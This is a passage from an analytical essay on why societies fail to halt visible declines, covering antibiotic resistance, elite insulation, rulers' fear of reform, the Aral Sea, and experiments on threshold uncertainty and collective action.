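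Miller (2017), in *Tree-based Estimation of Heterogeneous Dynamic Policy Effects*, found a similar average reduction, 8 per cent, using a method for finding differences between groups of fisheries. The estimates ranged from a 25 per cent reduction to a 20 per cent increase. The largest reductions were in fisheries with moderate catches just before the change.

The evidence is weaker for the number of fish left in the sea, which matters more than the catch. Isaksen and Richter review several studies that measured this directly and found no clear average effect, although one found that quotas helped stocks that were already overfished. Their own estimate, from a small sample of measured stocks, suggested a benefit but was too imprecise to be statistically significant. In *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (2010), Costello and several co-authors acknowledged that later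 studies had both supported and challenged their earlier findings.

Catch shares probably reduce fishery collapses on average, but by less than the first estimate suggested. Their effects cannot cleanly separate failures to coordinate from failures to perceive, because a quota system changes incentives and measurement at the same time. A government has to count the catch to enforce shares of it, and the counting itself may account for some of the benefit.

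### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so heavy use gradually makes a drug less effective for everyone. Scientists knew this almost from the start. Fleming warned in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), that it was not difficult to make microbes resistant in the laboratory, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in the body. *The discovery of antibiotics*, by ReAct, an international network that campaigns on resistance, dates the first observed case of penicillin resistance to 1947.

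Fleming warned about doses of penicillin that were too small, though people often remember his warning as one about overuse. In his illustration, Mr X has a sore throat, buys penicillin and takes too little of it. The surviving streptococci become resistant, he infects his wife, and she dies of pneumonia that penicillin can no longer treat. Fleming's moral was to "use enough". He blamed ignorance, and in his story the answer to the information test is clearly yes, because a Mr X who understood the danger would have taken a full dose, which would have been better for his own throat too.

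One report describes a warning closer to the modern one. Bill Frankland, a former student of Fleming's, told Imperial College London at the age of 106 that he had heard Fleming predict in 1936 that doctors would overuse penicillin. The printed lecture is better evidence of what Fleming thought, because Frankland was recalling a remark from about eight decades earlier, when penicillin was not yet a practical medicine.

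Overuse differs from Mr X's mistake in that everyone involved benefits now, while the harm from slightly more resistance falls on future patients, most of them strangers. A patient with a mild bacterial infection may recover a day or two sooner with an antibiotic. The doctor who prescribes it avoids an argument and the small risk of missing something serious. A farmer who doses a whole herd can keep animals healthy in crowded sheds, and the manufacturer sells more of the drug. Olson's problem also applies, because people who will one day catch a resistant infection don't know it yet and so cannot form a lobby.

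New antibiotics would replenish the supply, but the incentives to develop them are also poor. Hospitals sensibly keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so its maker sells little. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later.

In a *Lancet* study of September 2024, the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 from drug-resistant bacterial infections that they would have survived had the infections been treatable. Resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million deaths that year. The project forecast that resistance would directly cause 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050 if current trends continued. Deaths caused by resistance had more than halved since 1990 among children under five, but had risen by more than 80 per cent among people over 70.

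The comparison with fishing is imperfect because many people still die for lack of an antibiotic. The same study estimated that better care and better access to antibiotics could save 92 million lives by 2050. A flat charge on every dose, like the fine in the ten-user example, would discourage some of the uses that do the most good.

In September 2024, governments at the United Nations adopted a political declaration on antimicrobial resistance. They aimed to cut the associated deaths by 10 per cent by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. They also aimed for at least 60 per cent of countries to have funded national plans by then, helped by $100 million in international funding. An early draft had included a 30 per cent cut in the use of antimicrobials in farming. The final text replaced that figure with a promise to strive to reduce that use "meaningfully".

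For the next two years, the declaration mainly called for new institutions and plans, including an independent expert panel in 2025 and an updated global action plan by 2026. The World Health Organization and its partner agencies consulted in 2025 on how the panel should work. Meanwhile, the British government said in July 2025 that it would end the Fleming Fund, a £265 million programme that had helped poorer countries build laboratories and track resistance.

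A panel can inform governments and a plan can record their intentions, but neither gives people who benefit from an unnecessary dose any less reason to use it. The mortality estimates stop at 2021, so they cannot show whether the declaration has saved lives. Deaths in 2021 were already about halfway from the 2019 baseline to the target, but measures against COVID-19 had probably reduced other infections too.

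The information test gives different results for different uses of antibiotics. In a 2015 World Health Organization survey of people in 12 countries, 64 per cent believed that antibiotics work against colds and flu, which are viral illnesses that antibiotics cannot cure. A patient who learned this would usually have no reason to take them, so this part of the problem is a failure to perceive. Antibiotics may help with a mild bacterial infection, however, so a well-informed patient could still want them.

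A British trial gives some idea of how much information changes doctors' prescribing. Hallsworth and colleagues, in *The Lancet* (2016), reported on 1,581 general practices with high antibiotic prescribing. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to half of them, saying that they prescribed more antibiotics than 80 per cent of practices in their area. Over the next six months, those practices prescribed 3.3 per cent less than the others. The letters were cheap and the reduction was useful but small. A letter from the country's most senior doctor may also have worked partly by making doctors worry about their reputation.

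In the single-owner test, an owner who bore the cost of every present and future resistant infection would restrict low-value uses of antibiotics based on the evidence doctors already have. Owning a drug's patent would not create the same incentive, because a company whose patent expires in ten years has little reason to protect the drug's effectiveness after that and may prefer to sell as much as possible before competitors arrive.

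A government can act somewhat like an owner within its own borders. The Netherlands set compulsory targets for antibiotic use on farms and began comparing each farm's use with that of similar farms, and sales of antibiotics for livestock fell by about 70 per cent in the decade after 2009. But resistant bacteria cross borders with travellers, animals and food, so a country that limits its antibiotic use bears the whole burden of doing so and shares the benefit with countries that don't.

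In rich countries with good laboratories, then, the main failure has been a failure to coordinate. Elsewhere, the people who make decisions often cannot see the decline in their own hospitals. The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that 48 per cent of countries had sent no data to its resistance monitoring system for 2023, and that about half of those that had sent data lacked the systems to produce it reliably. If a hospital cannot test which drugs still work, its doctors may keep prescribing one that fails, or use a last-resort drug when an ordinary one would cure the infection. Both mistakes harm their own patients, so testing would change some prescriptions without any new rule. Testing would not remove the incentive to overuse drugs that still work, so these places need restraint as well as laboratories.

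## Why would those in charge let a visible decline continue?

In a commons dilemma, no single user can stop the damage, but a king, a minister or a planning agency often can, or can at least change the rules for everyone else. If they know of a decline and let it continue, the reason must lie in their own situation. They may not suffer from the decline themselves (elite insulation). They may suffer from it but fear that they would lose their position if they tried to remedy it. Or they may care mainly about the next few years.

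### Rulers who do not feel the damage

Diamond argued that an elite is especially likely to profit at everyone else's expense when its members can insulate themselves from the consequences. He mentioned rich Americans who live in gated compounds and drink bottled water. People who never drink tap water gain little from paying to clean it up.

He contrasted them with the Dutch, who join environmental organisations at a higher rate than any other nation. He asked Dutch colleagues why as they drove him across a polder, an area of reclaimed land, 22 feet below sea level. They told him that rich and poor both live down there, so if the dikes burst, everybody drowns. The example only partly supports his claim. The Dutch already shared this danger before the flood of February 1953, but they spent billions on stronger barriers only after it had killed nearly 2,000 people.

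In 2014, Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), a mathematical model that represents insulation precisely. It has four variables: the number of commoners, the number of elites, the renewable resources left in nature, and stored wealth. Only commoners work, turning natural resources into wealth. This wealth is like food in a granary that the elites control.

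Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, set out the equations with small changes. When food is short, each commoner gets a fraction Z of a full ration, and each elite gets κ times as much as a commoner. Each class then grows or shrinks according to what it eats:

Commoners' growth rate = a + (b − a) × min(1, Z)

Elites' growth rate = a + (b − a) × min(1, κZ)

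Here a is the growth rate of people with no food, which is negative, and b is the growth rate of people with a full ration or more. Suppose a is −4 per cent a year and b is 2 per cent, and let κ be 10, one of the values listed in *Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019).

| Share of a full ration each commoner gets | Commoners' yearly growth | Elites' yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
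| 100% | +2% | +2% |
| 67% | 0 | +2% |
| 50% | −1% | +2% |
| 10% | −3.4% | +2% |
| 5% | −3.7% | −1% |

The elite population keeps growing at the full rate until commoners are down to a tenth of a ration. Akhavan and Yorke proved that under these rules both classes eventually die out if there are any elites at the start. This is partly because a stable society would need both classes to stop growing at the same level of food, but the elites are still increasing when the commoners stop. In one simulation, which began with a thousand commoners for each elite, the commoners ended up with too little to live on even though wild food was slowly recovering.

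The 2014 paper repeatedly cited Tainter's work, but he was scathing about the paper in Discover's *Judging the Merits of a Media Hyped Collapse Study*. He said there was no evidence that elite consumption had caused any ancient society to collapse, and that societies without a hierarchy had collapsed too. He added that once modellers have chosen their assumptions, they can easily program mathematics that gives the outcome they want.

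Akhavan and Yorke's proof partly supports him, because it derives collapse from the assumption that the elite population always grows at least as fast as the commoner population. When they allowed some elites to become commoners, as younger sons may where the eldest inherits everything, the society could settle into a stable state. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, recall that an earlier version with no elites could also collapse. Elites are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse in these models. They also note that recent research has disproved the story of a population crash on Easter Island in the 1600s, which writers on collapse had long used as a standard example.

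Nobody in the HANDY model makes decisions; the elites eat and multiply at rates the modellers fixed in advance. The equations can show how long privileged rations delay the elites' hunger, but not whether hungrier elites would have changed course. Akhavan and Yorke warn that their results may not apply to societies that can plan their population and resource use. But the question of why rulers did nothing makes sense only for such societies.

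### When insulation hides the decline

Insulation can also keep rulers from knowing how bad things are. Diamond asked why the ruin of their land was not obvious to the Maya kings, who could surely see forests vanishing and hills eroding. Part of his answer was that they stayed well fed on wealth taken from commoners while everyone else slowly starved. This wealth gave them, he wrote, "the privilege of being among the last to starve". They were also busy fighting one another and putting on displays of wealth.

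Rulers' own meals are a poor measure of the harvest. In the table above, elites who judged the food supply by whether they got a full ration themselves would notice nothing until commoners were getting less than a tenth of one. Before that, they would depend on reports, and an official who expects to be blamed for a famine has a reason to play it down.

In Diamond's account of the Maya, the kings failed to perceive the decline because they did not feel the hunger, and they had a conflict of interest because their own stores were full. The historical basis of this account is disputed, and *A Critique* (2014) points to numerous other theories of the Maya collapse.

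### Rulers who fear the remedy

A ruler may feel a decline keenly and still refuse to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, offered an explanation. They wanted to know why political elites block technologies and institutions that would make their countries richer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Other things being equal, powerful people would welcome better technology and institutions. Reason's *Why Economic Backwardness Persists* draws attention to this premise, which is plausible because a richer country gives its rulers more to tax.
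2. Such changes often erode the advantages that keep incumbents in power, and so make it more likely that someone will replace them. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.
3. Rulers value power, and nobody can reliably compensate them for losing it. A new government that promised the old rulers a generous pension could stop paying.
4. Rulers therefore block a beneficial change when what they expect to lose with their office exceeds their share of the gain.

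Without the third premise, the people who stood to gain could simply buy the rulers out.

Acemoglu and Robinson found that rulers are unlikely to block change when they are very secure or face strong competition, and likely to block it in between. In an invented example of how this can happen, holding office is worth 100 coins to a ruler, and a reform would add 10 coins if he stays in office.

| Ruler | Chance of staying without reform | Chance of staying with reform | Expected coins without reform | Expected coins with reform | Choice |
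|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply entrenched | 99% | 98% | 99 | 107.8 | Allows it |
| Dominant but vulnerable | 90% | 70% | 90 | 77 | Blocks it |
| Facing strong rivals | 50% | 48% | 50 | 52.8 | Allows it |

An entrenched ruler can accept the reform because it hardly weakens him, and so can a ruler with strong rivals, who has little advantage left to lose. A ruler between these extremes has more reason to resist the reform because it would endanger his comfortable position.

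In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) also argued that higher political stakes make rulers more likely to block reform, while external threats can make them less likely to do so. If office were worth 300 coins instead of 100, the ruler with strong rivals would block the reform too, since he would expect 150 coins without it and 148.8 with it. The vulnerable ruler would allow the reform if refusing it left him open to invasion and so cut his chance of staying in power from 90 to 65 per cent.

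"Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective" uses the model to interpret the nineteenth century, when Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised while the landed aristocracy in Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked development. These outcomes were already known, so the interpretation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The model predicts that rulers will reform when they are barely entrenched or highly entrenched, and block reform when they are in between. A historian who judges how entrenched a ruler was only after learning what he did can therefore make almost any case fit.

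Acemoglu and Robinson wrote about rulers who prevented growth, but their reasoning also applies to decline when the remedy would shift power. For instance, a government may need independent inspectors to stop officials from stealing, but those inspectors may also expose ministers. Making such rulers share the losses, as the Dutch do on their polders, may not be enough, because they may already be losing money from the decline and prefer that to losing office. These cases count as failures to coordinate under the single-owner test, because an owner who could not be replaced would apply the remedy.

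### Looking only a few years ahead

Rulers who are neither insulated from the decline nor afraid of reform may still put off a remedy if its benefits would come too late to help them. A friend of Diamond's who visited Washington after the 2000 elections said the new leaders had a "90-day focus", meaning they talked only about problems that could cause a disaster within 90 days. A minister setting fishing quotas may be under similar pressure to focus on the short term.

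Voters can put pressure on those in charge to neglect prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

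On that estimate, a president who spent $100 million on preparedness would save the country about $1.5 billion but gain no votes, while spending the same amount on relief after a flood would win some. Healy and Malhotra concluded that these incentives lead the government to underinvest in preparedness, which substantially reduces public welfare.

The voting pattern does not by itself establish that voters are indifferent to the future, though the paper's title attributes it to their short-sightedness. People are more likely to notice a relief cheque than a flood that did not happen, so some voters might reward preparedness if they knew what it had saved them.

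A long-lived owner with no voters to please may also have reason to use up a resource. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) showed that a sole owner may do best by exhausting a stock that grows slowly. Suppose his fish are worth 100 coins and the stock grows at 4 per cent a year. If he leaves them, they will be worth 104 coins next year. If he sells them and invests the money at 10 per cent, he will have 110. After ten years, he would have 148 coins' worth of fish if he left them, or 259 coins if he sold them and invested the money.

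Real fish stocks grow proportionally faster when depleted, because the remaining fish have more food and space, so we might expect the owner to stop before he sells the last one. A common formula for yearly growth is r × N × (1 − N/K), where N is the stock, K is the most the sea can support and r is the fastest rate at which the stock can grow. Under this formula, leaving one more fish in the sea adds r × (1 − 2N/K) fish a year, and the owner keeps selling as long as that is below his interest rate.

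For a species with an r of 30 per cent, he stops when 0.3 × (1 − 2N/K) equals 0.1, with a third of the maximum stock left. If r is 4 per cent, an extra fish can never add more than 4 per cent, however few remain, so he sells them all.

The result depends on several assumptions. The price of fish has to stay roughly the same. If scarcity raised it by 6 per cent a year, the 104 coins' worth of fish would sell for a little over 110, and the owner would earn about as much by waiting as by selling. The last fish must cost less to catch than it sells for, and the owner must have somewhere safe to earn his 10 per cent. *Discounting, ethics, and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* lists similar conditions for a landowner comparing a growing tree with money in the bank, including that the tree has no value except as timber.

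Other economists have narrowed the result. Cropper's version requires a small starting stock. Sinn (1982) went further. He added one assumption from Gordon's work on fisheries to a similar model by another economist, Smith, and found that even a species with very low growth potential should survive.

Within its limits, though, Clark's argument is a reason not to call every depletion a coordination failure. His owner has no competitors, so the exclusive rights that Gordon's analysis favoured would change nothing. He also knows that he is depleting the fish. He has therefore failed neither to perceive the decline nor to coordinate against it; he has accepted it. Someone who objects has to say what is wrong with his calculation, perhaps that 10 per cent is too high a rate for weighing the interests of people not yet born. At 3 per cent, he would leave the fish in the sea, because 104 is more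 than 103.

### The Aral Sea

Soviet planners made a calculation of this kind about the Aral Sea, in the deserts of Central Asia, which in 1960 was the fourth-largest lake in the world by area. The government diverted more and more water from the two rivers that fed it, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, to irrigate crops, especially cotton. By early 1987 the sea's level had fallen by 12.9 metres, its area had shrunk by 40 per cent and it had lost two-thirds of its water.

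The geographer Philip Micklin recounts in *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988) that experts predicted the sea's shrinkage in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were planning the expansion of irrigation. Some thought the loss worthwhile because a cubic metre of river water would produce far more value on a field than in the sea. They considered it both desirable and inevitable that the Aral would eventually shrink to a remnant of brine. According to United Nations University's *Societal recognition of the Aral Sea problem*, a writer had already described the sea as a blunder of nature in 1908.

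The planners compared the income from irrigated farming with the tangible income from the sea, such as fish, and mostly dismissed other effects. Some scientists claimed that the sea had little effect on the climate beyond its shores. Others expected a hard crust of common salt to form over the dry bed and hold the more harmful salts in place, and a few optimists thought people might farm there. The planners ignored the small number of scientists who warned of serious harm.

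No crust formed, and by the 1980s the wind was carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year off the dry bed and dropping it over at least 150,000 square kilometres, including farmland. Summers grew hotter and winters colder. In the northern delta of the Amu Darya, the growing season shortened by about ten days, and cotton plantations had to switch to rice. Micklin writes that even the scientists who had warned of the damage had underestimated it.

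The worst losses fell on people near the water. The commercial catch fell from 48,000 tonnes in 1957 to zero by the early 1980s. A fishery that had reportedly supported 60,000 jobs disappeared, and people abandoned whole fishing villages. Canneries in two former ports, by then tens of kilometres from the shore, survived by processing fish brought from as far away as the Atlantic. In the Amu Darya delta, the muskrat catch dropped from 650,000 skins a year to 2,500. Soviet writers blamed worsening drinking water for a rise in intestinal illness, particularly among children.

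The planners in Moscow did not drink the water around the Aral Sea, and the political system kept much of the bad news from spreading. When scientists first recognised the problems of irrigation, the authorities forbade open discussion and allowed publication only in the classified press. A commission in 1975 recorded two opposing views. One was that the fall in the sea would do no serious harm, and the other was that it would do so much harm that the level had to be stabilised. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* reports that the commission forecast a level of 46.3 metres for 1990, assuming that irrigation would become more efficient. Nobody made the necessary improvements, and the actual level was 38 metres.

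In 1983, researchers sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a full report on the damage, with proposals for saving the region. According to United Nations University, the only reply was a negative one from the minister in charge of irrigation, with a statement from agricultural academicians who wanted to expand irrigation further. The top leadership had thus left the response to the ministry with the most to lose from a change of policy.

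The two tests give different results at different dates. Around 1960, one government controlled both rivers, the farms and the fishing fleet. It already expected the sea to shrink and accepted that loss, so telling it about the shrinkage would have achieved nothing. An owner who also believed that little else would suffer would probably have gone ahead too. The government's failure to perceive the coming salt storms and change in climate was partly self-inflicted, since warnings were available. Accurate information about these effects might have led to a more modest plan, because some of the damage fell on farming, which the planners valued. In one Soviet estimate from 1983, agriculture accounted for 42 per cent of the yearly losses along the lower Amu Darya.

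By 1983 the government had good information and was still expanding irrigation, so the answer to the information test is no. The government was in sole charge, but it was not a single owner in the other test's sense. It counted the cotton as its own, while the fishers and the sick children had no vote on the plan. An owner who also bore their losses would probably have stopped adding fields in a region where irrigation systems wasted about 40 per cent of the water they took. The later decline of the Aral Sea was therefore a failure to coordinate in the broad sense, caused by a conflict of interest.

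But such an owner might not have saved the whole sea. Micklin calculated that keeping it at its 1987 size would take about 30 cubic kilometres of river water a year, and it had received an average of 5.2 from 1981 to 1985. The best-informed Soviet experts thought better irrigation systems could save 10 to 22, and a comprehensive programme might cost 95 billion roubles. The rest would have required giving up farmland, in a basin where irrigated land produced more than 90 per cent of the harvest, or diverting water from Siberian rivers, a scheme the government had halted in 1986.

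When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan each inherited part of the Aral Sea. Micklin and Aladin's *Reclaiming the Aral Sea* describes how this led them to compete for the dwindling water, and by 2007 the sea had shrunk to 10 per cent of its original size. But most of the water was lost while a single government controlled both of the rivers feeding the sea, so only the decline after 1991 resembled a commons dilemma.

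## Can uncertainty about a decline prevent joint action?

Suppose two countries draw water from the same shrinking lake. If both cut back, each gains 6. A country that cuts back alone loses 4, because it gives up crops and the lake shrinks anyway. A country that does not cut back gets 0.

| | The other restrains | The other carries on |
|---|---|---|
| You restrain | +6 | −4 |
| You carry on | 0 | 0 |

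This is an assurance problem, in which each country gains from restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. If p is the chance that the other does, the expected gain from restraint is 6p − 4(1 − p), or 10p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 40 per cent. In the ten-user commons dilemma, by contrast, each user gained by taking an extra unit whatever the others did.

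If each government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will show restraint, restraint has an expected payoff of 1.8 − 2.8, or −1, so neither acts. Both can see the lake shrinking and would be better off restraining together. A more accurate survey of the lake wouldn't help, because each government is unsure what the other will do.

### Knowing that others know

Such doubts can remain even when both governments have the same facts. Suppose neither will hold back without scientific proof that the lake is in danger, and a scientist sends each of them a confidential report with that proof. Government A learns that B has the report, but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that B knows A has it too. If B doesn't know, B will expect A to carry on, and will carry on itself. A therefore thinks B is at most 30 per cent likely to hold back, so A carries on.

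The scientist could tell B that A has the report, but A might not hear of this and would then be unsure whether B knew that A had it. If she instead read the report aloud to both governments in one room, the facts would become what game theorists call common knowledge, meaning that each government would know them, know that the other knew them, and so on without end.

The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies serve largely to create common knowledge. The crowd at a coronation parade learns little new from it, but everyone there sees that everyone else is watching. Chwe applied the same idea to the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay heavily to reach a huge audience whose members know how many others are watching, which is especially valuable for products that people buy partly because others do. By his reasoning, a warning on national television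 can have more effect than the same figures in a report that thousands of people read separately.

Common knowledge of the danger may not be enough, since each government might still expect the other to carry on. They would also need to exchange promises. A promise is fairly believable in this game, because a government that plans to carry on gets 0 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying. Promises are less believable in a commons dilemma, where a liar profits from everyone he persuades to hold back.

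People may also hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Suppose ten factory workers all privately want change. One will complain in public whatever the others do. Two more will each complain once two people have, a fourth once three have, a fifth once four have, and so on. Only the first worker complains, so the other nine seem content. If the second worker becomes slightly braver and needs only one other complainer, he joins the first. The third then joins them, followed by the fourth, and so on until all ten are complaining.

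The workers' opinions have hardly changed, and nobody watching their public behaviour beforehand could have predicted the outcome. Kuran cited a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. This kind of silence can also hide a decline. If people who notice falling water levels or failing schools say nothing because they fear standing out, others may conclude that nothing is wrong.

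### Do people underestimate each other on climate change?

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would, but the average guess was 43 per cent, and it was too low in all 125 countries. The economist Peter Andre and three colleagues, who designed the questions, discuss the results in an interview in Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*.

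Each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others would pay went with a 0.46-point higher chance that the person was willing to pay too. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would raise the willing share by about 12 points, to 81 per cent. But people who are willing to pay may assume that others are too.

Researchers can separate these explanations by telling people the true figure. In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a few participants picked at random. Participants who learned that 79 per cent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming gave $16 (about 6 per cent) more than those given no figure. Learning that 62 per cent say they try to do so raised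 donations by $12.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, told people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens believe that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. Those who already believed this became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the change was too small to distinguish confidently from zero. They became no more willing to change how they lived or to support government action. In a follow-up in Brazil, the message did raise people's estimates of the consensus, by about 11 points. University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action* reports a similar result from Germany.

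In July 2026, Kevin Tiede and colleagues published five experiments with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes one in which 37 per cent of participants said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent did when given the chance. Participants guessed almost correctly how many others would say yes (34 per cent), but greatly overestimated how many would donate (23 per cent). In two later experiments, hearing that 68 per cent of people were willing to donate made participants say they were more willing, but did not noticeably change what they gave.

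In the lake example, p was the chance that the other country would act, not the chance that it approved of acting. People were too optimistic about others' donations, and learning the truth might have discouraged them.

Donations test the assurance idea only loosely, though. A euro for WWF does about as much good whether or not other people give, while a campaign for a carbon tax may be worth joining only if many others join. An experiment reported in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* broadly fits this distinction. Correcting people's beliefs about support for a carbon tax did not raise donations, but it did lower the reward people asked for to attend climate policy discussions with their peers.

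The beliefs of people close to government may matter more than those of donors. In early 2024, Oxford researchers surveyed 191 attendees of the United Nations Environment Assembly, including politicians and negotiators. Corporate Knights' *There's much more support for climate action than policymakers think, study finds* reports that the attendees put the share of people willing to pay 1 per cent at 37 per cent, whereas 69 per cent had said they were willing. A politician who heard the true figure might support a bolder policy, but might also suspect that many of the 69 per cent would change their minds when they had to pay. The WWF experiment provides some grounds for that suspicion.

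### A danger point nobody can locate

Uncertainty about nature can also prevent joint action, even among people who agree that a danger exists. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played a game in groups of ten.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, enough for ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip contributed paid each player 5 cents. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before contributing, the students proposed a group total and each pledged an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

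In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, so a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine gave their share, a player who withheld the five expensive chips in theirs would save €4.75, after subtracting 25 cents in lost returns, but lose €15 because the group would miss the threshold. As in the lake example, contributing paid as long as the others contributed. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than they had pledged.

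In another version, the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups succeeded. Even the smallest possible loss was more than twice what a player could save by withholding the expensive chips.

Cooperation collapsed when the loss was a known €15 but the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. A group was safe only if it contributed 200 chips, and each chip short of that added one percentage point to the chance of disaster. Withholding an expensive chip saved a player €1 but cost that player 15 cents in expected losses and 5 cents in returns. Contributing the chip was worth €2 to all ten players together. Uncertainty about the threshold had therefore turned an assurance problem into a commons dilemma, in which each player did best by withholding expensive chips even though the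 group did best if nobody withheld any.

None of the ten groups eliminated the risk of disaster, and only one reduced it at all, to 93 per cent. Groups contributed 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when they knew the threshold. Ten more groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, did about as badly. Uncertainty about the threshold lowered contributions, but uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

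Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty about the threshold is enough to prevent joint action. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, withholding one chip saves a player 95 cents but adds 1/R to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of 15/R euros. If the other players all do their part, a player should therefore keep contributing only if 15/R is at least 0.95, which means the range can be no more than about 16 chips wide.

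| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the 145-to-155 and 140-to-160 versions, as calculated. In the first, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the second, every group failed. Pledges also lost their value as the range widened, because players began using them to encourage others to give rather than to announce what they would give themselves. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and do not count as a replication.

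These students decided only once, while governments meet repeatedly and can see what others do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round game played by 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. Nine of ten groups reached the threshold when they knew it was $120. When it could be anything up to $240, only three of ten groups reached $120, the average threshold.

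Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning that put the threshold between $84 and $156 barely helped, with four of ten groups reaching $120. After one that put it between $108 and $132, seven of ten did, but only two reached the $132 that would have made them safe. With so few groups, the improvement from three to seven could have been chance. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold, so a vague warning can be better than none.

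Laboratory experiments with students are weak evidence about how states behave. The players were equals who risked a few euros or dollars, and the experimenters told them the exact odds. States differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose, they answer to voters and industries, and nobody can tell them the odds. They can also punish each other in ways the players could not. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries outside the treaty, which gave each country a reason to join once others had joined. The experiments do establish that people who see a danger, understand it and can talk to each other may still fail to avert it because they don't know exactly where it lies.

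### Who pays for better information?

Narrowing the range takes measurement, which somebody has to pay for. In the village with the well, suppose households think there is a one in 50 chance that each second watering does 1,200 coins of damage, and that otherwise it does none. If the damage is real and they find out, everyone stops and each household saves 1,150 coins. A survey of the well is therefore worth 23 coins to each household on average, and 460 to the village. If it costs 200 coins, the village should buy it, but no household will buy it alone, so the villagers stay ignorant unless they coordinate to pay for it.

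Measurements that benefit the whole world can depend on one country's budget. Charles David Keeling's record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii is now among the best-known evidence that the gas is accumulating, but it has a gap in early 1964 because budget cuts stopped the work. His memoir *Rewards and Penalties of Monitoring the Earth* (1998) describes repeated struggles to keep his measurements funded.

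The people who supply the data may also have a reason to distort it. A fisher who doesn't report part of his catch keeps the money from it but makes the estimate of the stock worse for everyone who fishes it. Stocks are hard to estimate even when catches are reported accurately, because nobody can observe a stock directly, and catches per boat can stay high until shortly before a crash if gear improves or the remaining fish gather in dense groups. Scientists and fishers disputed the estimates of northern cod for years before that stock collapsed.

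Other parties profit from delay and will pay to keep the evidence in dispute. In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of several American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month the industry published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for research. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

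Manufactured doubt can prevent joint action even if it convinces no one that the danger is imaginary. In the poker-chip game, widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 reduced the number of safe groups from four to none, even though every player still knew that disaster was possible. Doubt can also deter people who don't share it but expect others to. A voter who recognises that an advertisement is misleading may still expect it to fool his neighbours, and so decide that campaigning for a law is pointless.

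### Does the distinction collapse?

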